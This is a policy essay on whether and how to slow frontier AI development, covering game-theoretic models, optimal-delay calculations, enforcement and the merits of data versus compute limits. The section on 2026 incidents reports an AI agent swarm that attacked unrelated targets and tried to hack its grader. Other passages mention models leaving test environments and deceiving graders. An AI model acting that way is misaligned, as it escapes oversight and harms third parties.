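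Suppose a new level of capability would normally arrive every four months, and developers pause for eight. If chips and methods keep improving at full speed during the pause, developers could then go straight to the level they would have reached by that date anyway, losing the chance to study the one they skipped. If chips and methods stop improving too, each later level arrives eight months late and developers don't skip any.

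A real pause would fall in between. Companies buy chips because they expect to use them, so a long and credible pause would probably reduce orders. Carlsmith also expects methods to improve more slowly if fewer people work on them with less computing power for experiments. A short pause with a known end date is more likely to create an overhang, because companies have little reason to cancel a data centre over a six-month delay.

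As a small example, Anthropic recently delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 but continued smaller research projects. Amodei acknowledged in a note that these projects would make up for some, but far from all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

The overhang objection is a good reason to prefer gradual limits to an abrupt stop, and to lift a restriction in stages. But it does not show that slowing down is useless, because even after a jump, models are unlikely to be more capable than they would have been on the same date without the pause. Society may also have had more time to pass laws and improve defences, although Carlsmith warns that a sudden burst of progress could harm people who have not adapted to it.

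### Slowing down alone

A company that is ahead can slow down without losing its place, but not for long. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. This is why he called a six-week delay "very substantial". Between mid-October and 18 November, Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series.

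If the company that slows down is more careful than its rivals, a less careful one could become the first to build a dangerous model. Grace attributes this objection to the blogger Scott Alexander, who worried that campaigners would mostly slow America and discourage the friendliest companies. Carlsmith takes the objection seriously but sees some value in leaving the race even if the company falls behind, because it can still publish safety research for everyone and reduce the pressure on the others. Grace adds that a rule can be worth having even if it doesn't stop every dangerous project.

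The same worry about losing ground is central to the US administration's opposition. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal and said that "whoever wins AI wins". If the winner will have a lasting military and economic advantage, giving up even a few months could be a serious mistake. Carlsmith thinks many AI safety advocates dismiss this possibility too quickly, since an authoritarian state with the best AI might become impossible to remove. Romero also reports that China rejected the proposal as a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back.

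Amodei proposes slowing AI development while keeping China from catching up. He supports restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against stealing or copying models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures would help preserve an American lead, which companies could use to spend more time on safety. But they also give China a reason to see an invitation to slow down as an attempt to keep it behind, which makes the worldwide agreement he wants harder to reach.

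### Why the race may be a stag hunt

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives a common description of the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith, drawing on Grace's work, argues that AI may be more like a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together. Each hunter wants to cooperate if the others will, and otherwise goes off to catch a hare.

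He imagines two countries, one of them yours, that could build superintelligence. If your country rushes and builds it first, the risk of human extinction is 50%, and if humanity survives, your country shapes the world order. If the other country builds it first, the risk is 60%, and that country shapes the world order if humanity survives. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between the two.

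To work out what each country should do, we also need to know how bad it would be to live under the rival's order. Give your own order a value of 1, the rival's 0.5 and extinction 0, and assume that the compromise after a slowdown is worth 0.75. If both countries slow down, the expected value is 90% of 0.75, or 0.675. If both rush, assume that each is equally likely to win, and that the extinction risk depends only on who does. The values for your country are then:

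| | The rival slows down | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You slow down | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

You do better by matching the rival, because rushing gives you 0.35 rather than 0.20 if it rushes, and slowing down gives you 0.675 rather than 0.50 if it slows down. If the rival sees its own position the same way, both rushing and both slowing down are stable outcomes, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these values, slowing down is worth it if you think there is at least a 46% chance that the rival will do the same. Even imperfect inspections could therefore help, and telling everyone that the rival is bound to cheat could help start the race.

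Changing the assumptions can bring the prisoner's dilemma back. A country that values its rival's order at less than about a ninth of its own does better by rushing, even if the rival slows down. At the original value of one half, rushing is also better if a joint slowdown leaves the extinction risk above a third, instead of reducing it to 10%. Whether countries race therefore depends on how productive safety research would be, because those that expect little from the extra time have little reason to cooperate.

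Carlsmith does not claim that his numbers are right. He points out that a government may not believe in the danger at all. Such a government would rush whatever the other side did, and might not want an agreement. Trump's remark about winning is compatible with disbelief in the danger, or with the belief that losing to China would be nearly as bad as extinction. Evidence about the risk could change a government's disbelief in the danger, but would do much less to change its view of losing to China.

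The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. This is weak evidence that a slowdown agreement is possible, because a government can want the other side to report accidents without wanting to slow down. But the two countries would need a similar channel to make a slowdown agreement work.

### Who would enforce it

An agreement needs somebody to enforce it, and the enforcer could become dangerous too. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the RL start-up Mechanize, argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban, as some earlier moratoria had. He thought a long ban would require strong worldwide enforcement and would probably be bad overall. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, made a related objection to Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom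 Bunker, he complained that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects established companies to write rules that keep newcomers out.

Carlsmith also worries about power, but he is fairly optimistic about regulation within one country. The American aviation regulator can decide whether an aircraft is safe without building any, and several manufacturers can keep competing. An AI regulator could work the same way. Established companies might still have too much influence over it, but rules that apply only to the most expensive models would spare most start-ups.

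Separating these roles internationally is much harder. To check whether an American model is safe, inspectors might need to see how its developer trained it. If some of the inspectors worked for China, the United States would expect its secrets to reach Chinese developers. The countries could instead merge their projects, or one country could force the others to stop, but Carlsmith fears the resulting concentration of power.

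Enforcement also becomes more difficult with time. Data centres and advanced chips are relatively easy to find, but improved methods are harder to detect and reduce the compute a secret project needs. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. With Anson Ho's newer estimate of a tenfold fall every year, the first project would take one year and the second would take two. These estimates assume that a secret project improves its methods as quickly as today's open industry, which is unlikely if it has fewer researchers and chips.

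Governments could be confident that nobody was secretly improving AI methods only with surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself. He therefore thinks limits on compute could work for at least a few years, but is doubtful about pauses of several decades. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. The AI Futures plan is also meant to distribute power, though the verification it needs would still give someone access to very sensitive information.

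### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face supports part of the argument for slowing down. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded it. OpenAI had built models capable of this before it could reliably prevent it. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

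The incident does not show that slower progress would have prevented the attack. With another six months, OpenAI might have built a more secure test environment, or it might have used the same one. A rule requiring secure test environments might have prevented the attack without slowing capability gains, unless complying with it delayed development.

AI companies also delayed training runs or releases several times in 2026, but most delays were short and some affected only finished products. The US government caused two of them. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. The administration was therefore willing to hold back particular models while opposing a general slowdown. Both measures restricted access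 to existing models, so they may not have slowed work on the next ones.

OpenAI's pause in September was closer to a real slowdown. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, and says this came "at a real competitive cost". That suggests the pause was more than symbolic, but it doesn't show how much safer the models became.

Anthropic has given more detail about its six-week delay. It has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, Mynavi News reports. According to UA.News, it also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved sensitive models to isolated computers to make them harder to steal. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the improvements were not good enough by January. These changes are evidence that a company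 can use a delay for safety work. But Anthropic could have moved these people without postponing the training run, and the number of vulnerabilities doesn't show how many were serious.

Neither company stopped releasing models altogether. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the month it announced its delay, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic then put further frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. If capability doubles every four months, a six-week delay sets back the company that accepts it by about a third of a doubling, and the frontier as a whole by much less if its rivals continue.

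To learn more from the next pause, developers could measure how often the same model tries to leave its test environment or deceive its graders before and after the pause. They could then compare the improvement with what a similar team achieved without a pause. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could check the results, but they may not see everything they need. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets.

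## How much delay would be worth its cost?

Delaying advanced AI also delays its benefits. In most models of this trade-off, some delay is worthwhile if the risk is high and safety research is reducing it reasonably fast. The best length ranges from months to centuries, depending mainly on how fast the research goes and whether people not yet born count.

The greatest harm from delay may be deaths that better medicine would have prevented. Bostrom (2026) states in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or nearly 0.8% of the world's population. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, many of the people who die during a delay would otherwise have lived much longer. Delay also postpones economic growth and leaves people facing other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, for longer without AI's help.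 The harm would be far smaller if the delay only held back a slightly better chatbot.

### A toy model

The following model is original arithmetic, and all its numbers except the death rate are invented. Suppose that launching superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that safety research reduces this risk at a rate of r per year. After t years, the risk is p = 0.2 × e^(−rt). Waiting costs 0.8% a year, because that share of people die before they can benefit. If a successful launch is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0, the value of launching at time t is:

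V(t) = e^(−0.008t) × (1 − p)

Another year of waiting raises the chance of survival by about r × p, which is a proportional gain of r × p/(1 − p). It also loses 0.8% of the people who would have benefited. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger than the loss, so the best time to launch is when the two are equal:

p/(1 − p) = 0.008/r

The left side is the odds of catastrophe. A risk of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one to four. If r is 2%, the right side is 0.4, so the odds are already low enough and there is no reason to wait. If r is 10%, the odds have to fall to 0.08, which takes about ten years:

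| Rate of safety progress (r) | Risk at which to launch | Best wait | Value (0.80 if launched now) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Any risk below 29% | None | 0.80 |
| 5% | 13.8% | 7.4 years | 0.81 |
| 10% | 7.4% | 9.9 years | 0.86 |
| 30% | 2.6% | 6.8 years | 0.92 |
| 100% (the risk falls by 63% in a year) | 0.8% | 3.2 years | 0.97 |

The longest wait is justified when research progresses at an intermediate rate. If research achieves almost nothing, people die during the delay and the launch is hardly any safer. If it goes very fast, the risk soon becomes too small to justify waiting longer. At rates in between, the risk is still worth reducing after several years of work. With these numbers, the longest justified wait is just under ten years, when r is about 9%, and no wait is worthwhile if r is below 3.2%.

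The exact length of the delay matters less than it appears from the table. If r is 10%, waiting five years achieves about 80% of the gain from waiting ten, and any wait of up to 26 years is better than launching immediately. Getting r wrong matters more, because waiting ten years would waste lives if r were really 2%. Nobody has a good estimate of r, even after the pauses of 2026.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

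Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), has published a paper with a more detailed model of the same kind. He compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a heart patient who will certainly die without it, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. In this paper, he takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

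His simplest calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true if the risk is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

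These limits say little about when to launch, because people could also wait until it is safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delays for different starting risks and rates of safety progress:

| Fall in risk per year | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
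| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

For a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months in Bostrom's model and about ten years in the toy model, mainly because Bostrom assumes a higher death rate. He assumes people have 40 years left on average, which means 2.5% of them die each year. If the toy model used 2.5% instead of 0.8%, its best delay would fall to zero, because 0.025/0.10 equals the starting odds of 0.25.

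But 2.5% of the world's population is over 200 million people, more than three times the number who die each year. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so a constant rate of 2.5% overstates deaths in the first years of waiting. A rate of 0.8% becomes too low over several decades, as today's population ages, but it is more accurate than 2.5% for a wait of ten years.

A more elaborate version of the model divides safety research into phases. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system ready to launch, since they can then test the system itself and use it to help with the research. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for another year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending just as the rate drops to 5%.

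In another scenario, building the system takes five more years, during which the risk falls by only 5% a year. If developers could skip those years, the best plan would be to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This result supports a pause at the dangerous stage and counts against a general slowdown that begins years earlier.

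The plan depends on developers pausing. In this scenario, going fast and then pausing would reduce the risk from 20% to about 10%. If a developer went fast and launched immediately because a competitor was close behind, the risk would stay at 20%, compared with about 15% after five slow years. The leading developers are only a few months apart, so none of them could pause alone for 1.3 years without falling behind.

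A fixed launch date is also worse than a rule that responds to new evidence. When Bostrom adds safety tests to this scenario and assumes nobody knows the starting risk, developers launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. The average delay rises from 1.3 to 3.2 years, and the average risk at launch falls from 20.2% to 17.3%.

The best date also differs by person. In the toy model with an r of 10%, an 80-year-old who has a 5% chance of dying each year should want an immediate launch. A healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying is about 0.07% a year, should prefer to wait about three decades, or somewhat less because that chance rises with age. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would favour a shorter delay. However, if the people in charge are always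 healthy and middle-aged, they may keep postponing the launch.

Bostrom does not recommend a particular policy, because nobody can simply choose a launch date and trying to delay AI could do harm. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse another one when they need it. If a pause exempts national security, research may move from companies to the military. He adds that people may support or oppose some measures that would slow AI, such as taxes on data centres, mainly for other reasons, but that it would help to know whether the slowing is good or bad. People may also judge privacy law mainly on other grounds, and it would help to know whether any slowing of AI it causes is good or bad.

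### Objections to the person-affecting model

Most of the published criticism concerns what the model counts. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that, besides long and healthy lives for themselves, ordinary people want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replies that people also want their parents to live, which favours an earlier launch, and that he left the wish for humanity to survive for a separate analysis. This is a fair description of his paper, but the paper therefore leaves out a major reason for caution that many existing people share.

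Another reader argues that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to bet humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom answers that he considers the person-affecting view only one part of a more complicated morality. He also claims that it describes actual politics better than concern for all possible future people does, since governments spend much more on current citizens than on later ones. The reader replies that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

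Even a fairly small concern for future generations can make the best delay much longer, as a third reader calculated. If people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, and the starting risk of 20% falls by 10% a year, the best delay increases from eight months to 11 years. People would then expect to live for about 1,008 years instead of 1,120. By Bostrom's formula, the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

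Others think people could live longer without superintelligence, through medical research into ageing or through cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing would justify a longer wait. He writes that launching superintelligence in 50 years might make sense if people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would soon fall by 90%. But he does not estimate how likely this is, and he notes in the comments that research into ageing has been slow. Less advanced AI might speed up this research, which he considers another reason to pause late instead of early.

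The model also treats failure as death, but AI could instead let a few powerful people dominate everyone else forever. If failure were as bad as success is good, the model's best wait at an r of 10% would increase from 10 years to 17.

### When future people count

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost when technological progress is delayed. If humanity could eventually settle the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies with about 10^13 stars, and ten billion people could live around each star, each second of delay would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. If future people count as much as existing ones, this looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry.

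He concluded that it is a reason to be careful instead. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. If more than a billion years are at stake, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, since 1% of a billion is ten million.

The 2026 paper does not reverse this conclusion. Bostrom already wrote in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view would have to balance speed against safety, because people who died before a glorious future arrived would not benefit from it. The two papers differ in whose lives they count, and neither shows which view is right. The earlier argument also requires giving a lot of weight to lives in the distant future, though maybe somewhat less than to lives today, and believing that most of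 the possible future depends on what happens this century.

### Economic growth and the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studied a similar gamble in which the main benefit is money. He imagines that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year it is used. Society has to decide how long to use it.

Jones's rule compares the ratio of growth to risk, here 10%/1% = 10, with the value of a year of life divided by annual consumption. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times as much. As people get richer, they value life more relative to extra consumption. Under the rule, they should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption.

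How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. If γ is 1, people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% total risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is only 5, so they shouldn't use AI at all.

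A second model replaces the annual risk with a single risk at the moment of adoption. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10%, and the death rate falls by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much wealth can improve someone's life. Longer life justifies a much larger risk, because a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both improve a person's chance of being alive next year. This helps explain why Bostrom, in whose model AI makes people live 35 times as long, accepts such high risks. Someone who mainly expects AI to make people richer should be far more cautious.

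In Jones's model, if AI only makes people richer, giving more weight to future generations reduces the acceptable risk, as in *Astronomical Waste*. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every future generation would live longer. This result depends on comparing adoption now with no adoption ever. If people could adopt AI safely in 30 years, nearly all those generations would still live longer, so there would be little reason to take the risk now.

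Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling. He treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people consider extinction much worse. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) added optimal pauses to the model. He later reported that an error in his code had hidden some cases in which a pause is best.

### Irreversible harm and the "time of perils"

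In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman also considered when to adopt a technology that could do great good and great harm. According to Jones's summary, they showed that delaying adoption can be best if the harm is partly irreversible.

The value of a delay can depend on whether the harm is reversible, as an invented example shows. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be good, with a total value of 100, or harmful. Waiting a year reveals which, but reduces the value of a good technology to 90. People would not adopt a harmful one, so waiting is worth 45 on average. If people can withdraw a harmful technology after losing only 5, adopting it immediately is worth 47.5 on average, and waiting is a mistake. If the harm is permanent and amounts to a loss of 120, adopting it immediately is worth −10 on average, and waiting is much better.

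If people can learn about a technology's harms only by using it, they can begin where mistakes are easy to undo and expand gradually. This works well for an AI system that might give bad medical advice, but less well for one that could escape human control, since good behaviour in a few hospitals is weak evidence of how it would behave with more power.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later extended with Philip Trammell, gives a reason to go faster. In his model, economic activity increases the risk of extinction and spending on safety reduces it. Richer people gain less from buying more goods, so they are willing to spend a larger share of their income on staying alive. A society goes through a "time of perils" when it can build very dangerous technologies but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. The main conclusion, as Bostrom summarises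 it, is that faster growth can raise the chance of long-run survival by shortening this period, even if it makes the near future more dangerous.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the period would last 100 years with a 0.5% risk of extinction each year. The chance of surviving it would be about 61%. If faster growth cut the period to 50 years but raised the annual risk to 0.8%, the chance would be about 67%. If faster growth raised the annual risk above 1%, it would make survival less likely.

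This argument is persuasive for dangers that continue year after year, such as nuclear war. It is weaker for a single dangerous event like the launch of superintelligence, because reaching it sooner does not make it safer and leaves less time to prepare. The argument also assumes that richer societies spend more on safety. Competing AI companies may not, because each would pay the full cost of its own precautions while everyone shared the benefit.

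### Discounting and other dangers

Discounting means giving less weight to benefits that arrive later, and it can make the best delay longer or shorter. In Bostrom's model, with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, a discount rate of 3% a year increases the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years. AI's main benefit in that case is centuries of extra life, and discounting reduces their value much more than that of the next few decades. But if AI also makes each year of life twice as good, the best delay drops to zero, because people who discount the future want the better life to start soon.

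The toy model always behaves like this second case because it assigns no value to life before the launch. Adding a 3% discount rate would raise the annual loss from waiting from 0.8% to 3.8% and remove the ten-year wait. The effect of discounting therefore depends on whether AI mainly lengthens life or improves it.

The risk of a different catastrophe during the delay also matters, especially to people who care about future generations. If they assume that superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers, each year of waiting costs them the chance that one of those dangers strikes first. In the toy model, the best wait depends on this chance and on who counts:

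| Who counts, and the annual chance of another catastrophe | Annual cost of waiting | r = 2% | r = 10% | r = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people, no other danger | 0.8% | None | 10 years | 3 years |
| Existing people, 1% | 1.8% | None | 2.7 years | 2.4 years |
| Everyone including future people, 0.1% | 0.1% | 72 years | 30 years | 5 years |
| Everyone including future people, no other danger | One billionth | 760 years | 168 years | 19 years |

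The last row assumes that each year of delay loses a billionth of the possible future. Someone who cares about the distant future should therefore want to wait for centuries only if the world is otherwise very safe and safety research keeps making progress throughout. A 0.1% annual chance of extinction from other causes shortens the best wait from 168 years to 30 when r is 10%.

If safety progress is very fast, all four assumptions imply a wait of 2 to 19 years, so the people who hold them could agree to pause for the first two years. If safety progress is slow, they disagree completely, because existing people gain nothing from waiting while future generations gain a great deal. Bostrom sees another reason to keep the pause short. He thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time developers can first build superintelligence, they are more likely to rise than to fall, for example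 because less advanced AI might help people make biological weapons.

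## Is restricting data a good way to slow AI?

Even if slowing AI is worthwhile, a broad restriction on data is a poor way to do it, because developers can copy data, move it abroad and replace much of it, and nobody can predict how long the delay would be. Limits on computing power have fewer of these problems. Data restrictions are more promising for the narrower purpose of keeping specific dangerous knowledge out of models.

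### Licences, a cartel and an alliance

In 2022, when artists were protesting against image generators trained on their work, some people worried about AI risk suggested slowing AI through the courts. Developers would have to buy a licence from the owner of every work they trained on. Because developers had licensed very little at the time, supporters expected the rule to leave developers with less data and weaker models. Donors could pay for the lawsuits, as the investor Peter Thiel had paid for the one that bankrupted the news site Gawker.

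Another proposal was a cartel of data owners modelled on OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. After Arab producers cut off supplies to the United States and other countries in 1973, the price of oil quadrupled within months. Publishers, website owners and users might raise the price of text in the same way by bargaining together. But people burn oil and have to buy more, whereas a developer can use one copy of a text to train every later model. A data cartel would also involve millions of website owners, compared with OPEC's original five members, and many of them would sell for less than the cartel's price. Common Crawl already gives away copies of their pages.

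The broadest plan was an alliance between AI safety advocates and people who object to AI for other reasons, such as artists, privacy campaigners and badly paid data workers. Some of its supporters preferred lawsuits to new safety laws, because companies can lobby legislators but not judges.

Lawsuits can also backfire. When authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use (Publishers Weekly, 2025). He did not extend this to the pirated copies in Anthropic's permanent library. The authors later won a large settlement over the piracy, but other developers can now cite the fair use ruling in their defence, although it doesn't bind other courts.

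### Barnett's case against the alliance

Matthew Barnett had some sympathy for delaying AI, but he opposed allying with artists to restrict data. He argued in 2022 that progress depends on data, compute and better algorithms, and that restricting any one of them affects what kind of AI developers build as well as how fast they build it. In his view, artists would choose the restriction that protects their income, which would make AI safer only by coincidence and could even make it harder to align.

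Barnett also worried that a bad rule would be hard to replace. A legislature that has just overhauled copyright for artists may not want to revise it again when safety researchers know better what rules they need. He therefore preferred to wait and argue openly for rules designed to prevent a catastrophe. He expected people to accept such rules as AI advanced, because people naturally care about human extinction.

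He made an exception for people who expected very powerful AI within five years, because they might never get a better chance. Those five years end in late 2027, so people who expect such AI very soon could use his exception to justify an alliance now. But his prediction about public opinion has been fairly accurate. Citing safety, employees and leaders of AI companies have since called for a slowdown or for the means to bring one about. Campaigners can now ask directly for a slowdown or for government licensing of dangerous models. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect American courts to allow such licensing.

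Some of Barnett's readers thought he had given up on the artists too early. Safety advocates could show artists a well-designed proposal and work with those who liked it. Artists and people who lose their jobs to AI will demand new rules anyway, and the rules may be worse if nobody who understands AI risk has talked to them. These are good reasons to talk to these groups, but not to support every restriction they propose.

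Privacy campaigners may be even less suitable allies for a slowdown. One veteran of the internet privacy campaigns of the 1990s said the movement cares much more about what a model does and how its use affects people than about its size. On this view, privacy campaigners would support research into fairer or better-aligned models but have little interest in banning large ones. The European cases fit this description. noyb objected that Meta was using people's posts without their consent, and the size of Meta's model would not have mattered if users had consented. Many artists would likewise drop their opposition if developers paid them.

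### Data and compute compared

Governments could instead limit the compute that developers use. Compute does better than data on most of the tests that determine whether a limit would work:

| | Training data | Compute for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors detect its use? | Rarely, without access to the developer's files | Often, because large data centres are visible and use a lot of power |
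| Can anyone deny access? | Before publication, but hardly afterwards | Yes, sellers and cloud companies can refuse customers |
| Is the supply concentrated? | No, apart from some private archives | Yes, a few companies control the main steps |
| Does a limit reach every country? | Only if each country adopts and enforces it | Partly, through export controls on those few companies |
| Can governments lift it in steps? | Yes, but the effect of each step is hard to predict | Yes, by raising a cap on chips or operations |

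The main difference between data and chips is that anyone can copy data. A compute-optimal model at Grok 4's scale would need 41 trillion tokens, which take up about 164 terabytes at four bytes per token. They would fit on seven large hard drives, which one person could carry onto a plane. By contrast, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips use more than 25 megawatts of electricity, before counting cooling and networking. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

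Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a response to a 2023 call for a six-month pause, argues that data and compute are both easy to obtain, so violations of a pause would be almost impossible to detect unless a whistleblower came forward. This is right about data and small amounts of compute, but a training run like Grok 4's requires a facility that is difficult to hide. The paper's stronger point is that, under American law, a company that gathers a dataset without infringing copyright or breaching a contract has a good but untested argument that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gives it the right to train on that data.

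People also get around limits on compute. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI compute. Epoch combined two estimates, one based on chips that reportedly disappeared from legal supply chains and the other on sellers in China's grey market. The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected, which nobody knows. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which American rules generally allow.

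This smuggling is serious. If all the smuggled chips were in one place and each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in about three weeks. But they make up only about 3% of the world's AI compute, and Epoch notes that they can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Even a leaky chip restriction therefore raises costs for everyone who gets around it, whereas a dataset, once leaked, can be copied for almost nothing.

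A compute limit also restricts most of the substitutes for data that a data limit would encourage. Developers need compute to generate synthetic text, run RL environments, train larger models and train repeatedly on the same text. However, better algorithms gradually weaken a compute limit.

Governments could gradually lift limits on either compute or data. They could double a cap on training compute each year and use scaling laws to estimate the effect. They could also release data one source at a time, but a million medical papers would have a very different effect from a million product reviews, and researchers can't yet predict these effects well.

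### What else a data limit might change

A developer short of human text has a reason to rely more on RL, which needs little of it. Some people who worry about alignment think this shift would be bad for safety. A model that has only learned to predict text mostly imitates what people write, whereas RL rewards whatever gets a high score, including unintended tricks such as hacking the grader. Synthetic data could also cause problems, because one model's errors can pass to the next through more text than anyone could check.

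This argument is plausible, but developers already spend heavily on RL and synthetic data because they work, so a data restriction might not increase their use much. A restriction could even benefit safety, because developers who had to pay for each source would probably choose sources more carefully and keep better records of what their models were trained on. Nobody has measured whether models trained with less human text are harder to oversee.

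Restricting data collection would give an advantage to companies that already own a lot of data, as the GDPR seems to have done for some large firms. Google and Meta, for example, could ask users for permission to train on data the companies already hold. Governments might find it easier to supervise a handful of such companies than hundreds of developers. But these companies aren't necessarily careful about safety, and developers that ignore the law would also gain an advantage.

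A broad restriction would also affect safety research. Barnett pointed out that researchers can generally obtain any public data that might help with alignment, and that a strict copyright law could stop them. The loss would matter most for work that examines the training data itself. Subramani and colleagues could count how many email addresses a model had memorised only because they had access to its training data. Commercial licences rarely let buyers publish the data they have bought, so under mandatory licensing outsiders would have fewer open datasets to study.

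Ending a data restriction could also cause a jump in capability. People would keep writing while it was in force, so developers would have more text available when it ended. Under a compute limit, chips would accumulate more slowly because companies would order fewer. The size of the jump would depend on how much the data restriction had slowed AI. It could be dangerous if the restriction had delayed AI by years, but not if it had barely slowed it. In the example where Chinchilla's developer lost half its text, getting it back would be worth about as much as 1.5 to 7 months of growth in compute.

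### What licences would cost

The best-known price for training data comes from the settlement of a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per book. Silicon Canals reports that authors and publishers had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 listed works by April, and that Anthropic is paying in four instalments between October 2025 and September 2027. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls the settlement the largest sum ever recovered in a copyright case and notes that several people have appealed.

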